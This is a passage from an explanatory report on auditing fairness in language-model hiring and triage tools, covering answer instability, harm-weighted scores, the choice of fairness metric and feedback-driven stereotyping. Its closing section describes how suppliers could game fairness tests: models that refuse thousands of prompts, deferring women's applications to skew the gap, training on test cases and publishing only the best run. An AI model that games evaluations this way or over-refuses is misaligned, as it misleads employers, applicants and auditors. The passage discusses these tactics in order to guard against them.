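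Some answers change for reasons unrelated to sex or race. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of emergency triage, measured this by giving a model 500 identical cases twice. It also swapped names within a group, such as one Black woman's name for another. The invented record includes these within-group swaps. After the correction, they change 2.5% of answers, compared with 3.7% when the sex of the name changes. Much of the remaining 3.7% is therefore probably due to the model's general sensitivity to small changes rather than to sex.

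The record gives both the share of answers that change and the net advantage, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. *Instability Floors* (2026) reports a simulation in which the usual significance test almost never detected such offsetting changes.

### Weighting errors by the harm they do

A missed cancer and a slightly biased news summary shouldn't count equally. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, tested eight models on twelve datasets from nine areas of use and weighted the results by how much harm bias could do. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health have a weight of 3. Education, recommendations and translation have a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chatbots have a weight of 1. Each dataset gives a fairness score between 0 and 1, and the total is

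100 × sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights

Mekky and colleagues report that the weights substantially changed the ranking of the models, with GPT-4.1, for instance, falling from second place with 60.3 points to 47.6 points. The scores they published for each dataset don't support this. GPT-4.1's twelve scores have a simple average of 48.6, and it ranks fifth with or without the weights. By this calculation, the weights only swap two pairs of neighbouring models. They have little effect partly because half of the datasets are in the most serious tier.

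The total also hides differences between datasets, which matter more than the weights. GPT-4.1 scored 0.10 on one mental health dataset and 0.77 on film recommendations. Someone choosing a résumé screener needs only the recruitment result, where GPT-4.1 scored 0.68, close to the best score of 0.71.

A more basic objection is that weights hide a value judgment behind a number. Mekky and colleagues accept that their weights contain such judgments and invite users to change the weights. Leaving the weights out doesn't avoid the problem, because a simple average counts a biased film list as much as a biased diagnosis. A supplier can best answer the objection by publishing every line of the record, so readers can apply their own weights.

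For a tool with one use, the weights should apply to the different kinds of error. In the invented record, the correction gives places to an additional 80 able women and takes them from 100 able men. If every able applicant counts equally, that is a net loss of 20. On this count alone, the correction is worthwhile only if a place gained by an able woman matters at least 1.25 times as much as one lost by an able man. The hospital might still have good reasons to adopt it, such as a belief that penalising people for maternity leave is wrong in itself, or an expectation that the small loss will disappear in a larger test. But it would have to state its reason, which an applicant could then dispute.

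### Who should choose the standard

When members of the public are asked to choose how to compare groups, their answer can depend on how the question is worded. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) asked 109 science and engineering students in Zurich to judge an algorithm that gave unemployed people places in a job coaching programme. All the students saw the same results for Black and white job seekers and chose one of four ways to compare the two groups.

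| Comparison | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that were correct | 77% | 72% | 5 points |
| Share of those able to find a job with coaching who got a place | 78% | 69% | 9 points |
| Share of everyone who got a place | 88% | 67% | 21 points |
| Share of everyone who got a place and found a job | 69% | 46% | 23 points |

Half the students chose without guidance. The others first decided who benefits from a place, and then whether people who would find a job deserve a place more than people who would not. Their answers determined the comparison.

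The paper's figures imply that without guidance, 19 of 54 students chose the accuracy comparison and 17 chose the one limited to people able to find a job. With guidance, 6 of 55 reached the accuracy comparison and 31 reached the one limited to people able to find a job. This is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it looks, because three of the six possible routes through the questions led to the latter comparison, so students who answered at random would have reached it half the time. Kandul and colleagues also report a significant rise in choices of the last comparison in the table, but the implied change, from 4 students to 10, could be chance.

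After choosing a comparison and calculating the gap, the students rated how fair the decisions were. Their ratings depended on the size of the gap, and the choice of comparison made no clear difference beyond that. A supplier could therefore make the same decisions seem fairer by publishing the 5-point gap instead of the 23-point one. Kandul and colleagues warn that guidance about fairness can be used to manipulate people.

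The students were outside observers, and people who need a job might answer differently. Still, the experiment is a good reason to choose the standard before seeing the results and to also publish the gap under the main alternative standards. In the invented record, the supplier could add the shares of all men and of all women who were recommended.

The employer should probably make the final choice of standard for a screening tool, because it knows what the job requires and is legally responsible for its decisions. The supplier benefits from whichever standard makes its product look best. Applicants suffer much of the harm from a bad choice, so the employer should ask some of them for their views first, preferably wording the question in more than one way.

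### Testing again after updates and feedback

A record describes one version of a model with one prompt. In a new version, the gap may change size or direction, as it did in the audits of successive models. The employer should ask the supplier to announce every update and to keep the old version available until the new one has passed the tests. Most of the paired tests can run automatically overnight, because nobody has to judge the answers. Tests with recruiters take much longer, so the employer might repeat them only after a large change.

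A tool that learns from its own results can become biased without any update. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a hiring game that psychologists had first given to people. The model fills 40 jobs in an imaginary city. For each job, it chooses among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and is then told whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job, but the model isn't told this.

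The jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Wu and colleagues measured how unevenly a group's hires were spread over the classes:

stratification = 2 − average entropy of each group's hires

Entropy measures how evenly something is spread. It is 2 if a group's hires are divided equally among the four classes and 0 if they are all in one class. Stratification therefore runs from 0 to 2, and a group whose hires are split equally between two classes scores 1.

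| Who chose | Stratification |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The models gave each group its own kind of job based on a few early successes. If the first Tufa doctor did well, the model kept hiring Tufa doctors and did not try doctors from other groups, even though they were just as good. The jobs each group got varied between runs, so these stereotypes mostly did not come from the models' training. Newer and larger models separated groups by job more than older ones did, although newer models usually do better on ordinary bias tests. These models have since been replaced, and the trend is a reason to repeat the game with their successors.

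This bias would not show up in a record of successful hires. Since all applicants are equally good, any strategy produces about 36 successes in 40. The employer loses nothing, but a Weki who wants to be a doctor may never get the chance. A paired test before the tool went into use would also miss the bias, because the preference would not exist yet. To detect it, a supplier has to run the tool several times through a long series of decisions with feedback and compare which jobs each group gets.

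The game probably exaggerates the risk for a résumé screener, because the model was given only each applicant's group name. In a version about placing refugees in cities, adding each person's age and education reduced stratification by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it by only 0.42. Real employers also get slower feedback than the model did in the game.

Telling the models to be fair helped only sometimes. What worked best was a bonus for variety, worth

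1 / (1 + number of people already hired from that group for that class of job)

The first Weki hired for a class of job earns the model a bonus of 1, as much as a successful hire. The second earns 0.5 and the third 0.33. Most models then spread the jobs more evenly than random choice would. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such a bonus can reduce the number of successful hires if the groups really differ, for example in education. An American employer that rewarded a tool for choosing people by race would also risk breaking the law. For most screeners, it seems better to leave group membership out of the feedback and give the model more facts about each person. The employer should then check the results by group.

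### Can a supplier game the record?

A supplier that knows the limits in advance can aim for them without making its tool any fairer, which is a serious objection to publishing a single target. A small gap can mean that a model is bad at the task, as with the untrained models in the housing study. When Mekky and colleagues tested models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the three small Llama models had the smallest differences between groups but scored only 12% to 25% on the task, while the larger models scored 46% to 60%.

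Refusals can also distort a score. On one mental health dataset, Llama 3B refused more than 6,200 prompts, often because they mentioned minors or teenagers. A supplier could exploit this by having its screener refer every difficult application from a woman to a human reviewer, so that those cases never count towards the fairness gap.

Several measurements are harder to game when improving one can worsen another. In the invented record, choosing at random would narrow the gap but reduce the share of able candidates on the shortlist to 40%. Declining to judge women's applications would show up in the abstention line, and refusing to distinguish between groups would lower the score on legal questions. A supplier could still choose limits its tool already meets, so the employer should set the limits, or at least agree to them, before the test.

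Suppliers can also train a model on the test cases, so the record should explain the method and include only a few examples. An outside tester should keep the other cases secret and write new ones from recent job advertisements. If a supplier runs the test twenty times and publishes only the best result, only a log of every run would reveal it. The outside tester is the obvious choice to keep that log.

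These precautions won't stop a determined supplier, but keeping the targets secret would leave employers and applicants with nothing to check. The employer can also collect evidence that the supplier can't prepare for. In the invented record, the recruiter reads ten résumés for each vacancy, chosen at random from those the screener did not recommend. After 100 vacancies, the hospital has a sample of 1,000 résumés and can check whether the screener is passing over able women more often than it would expect from the record.
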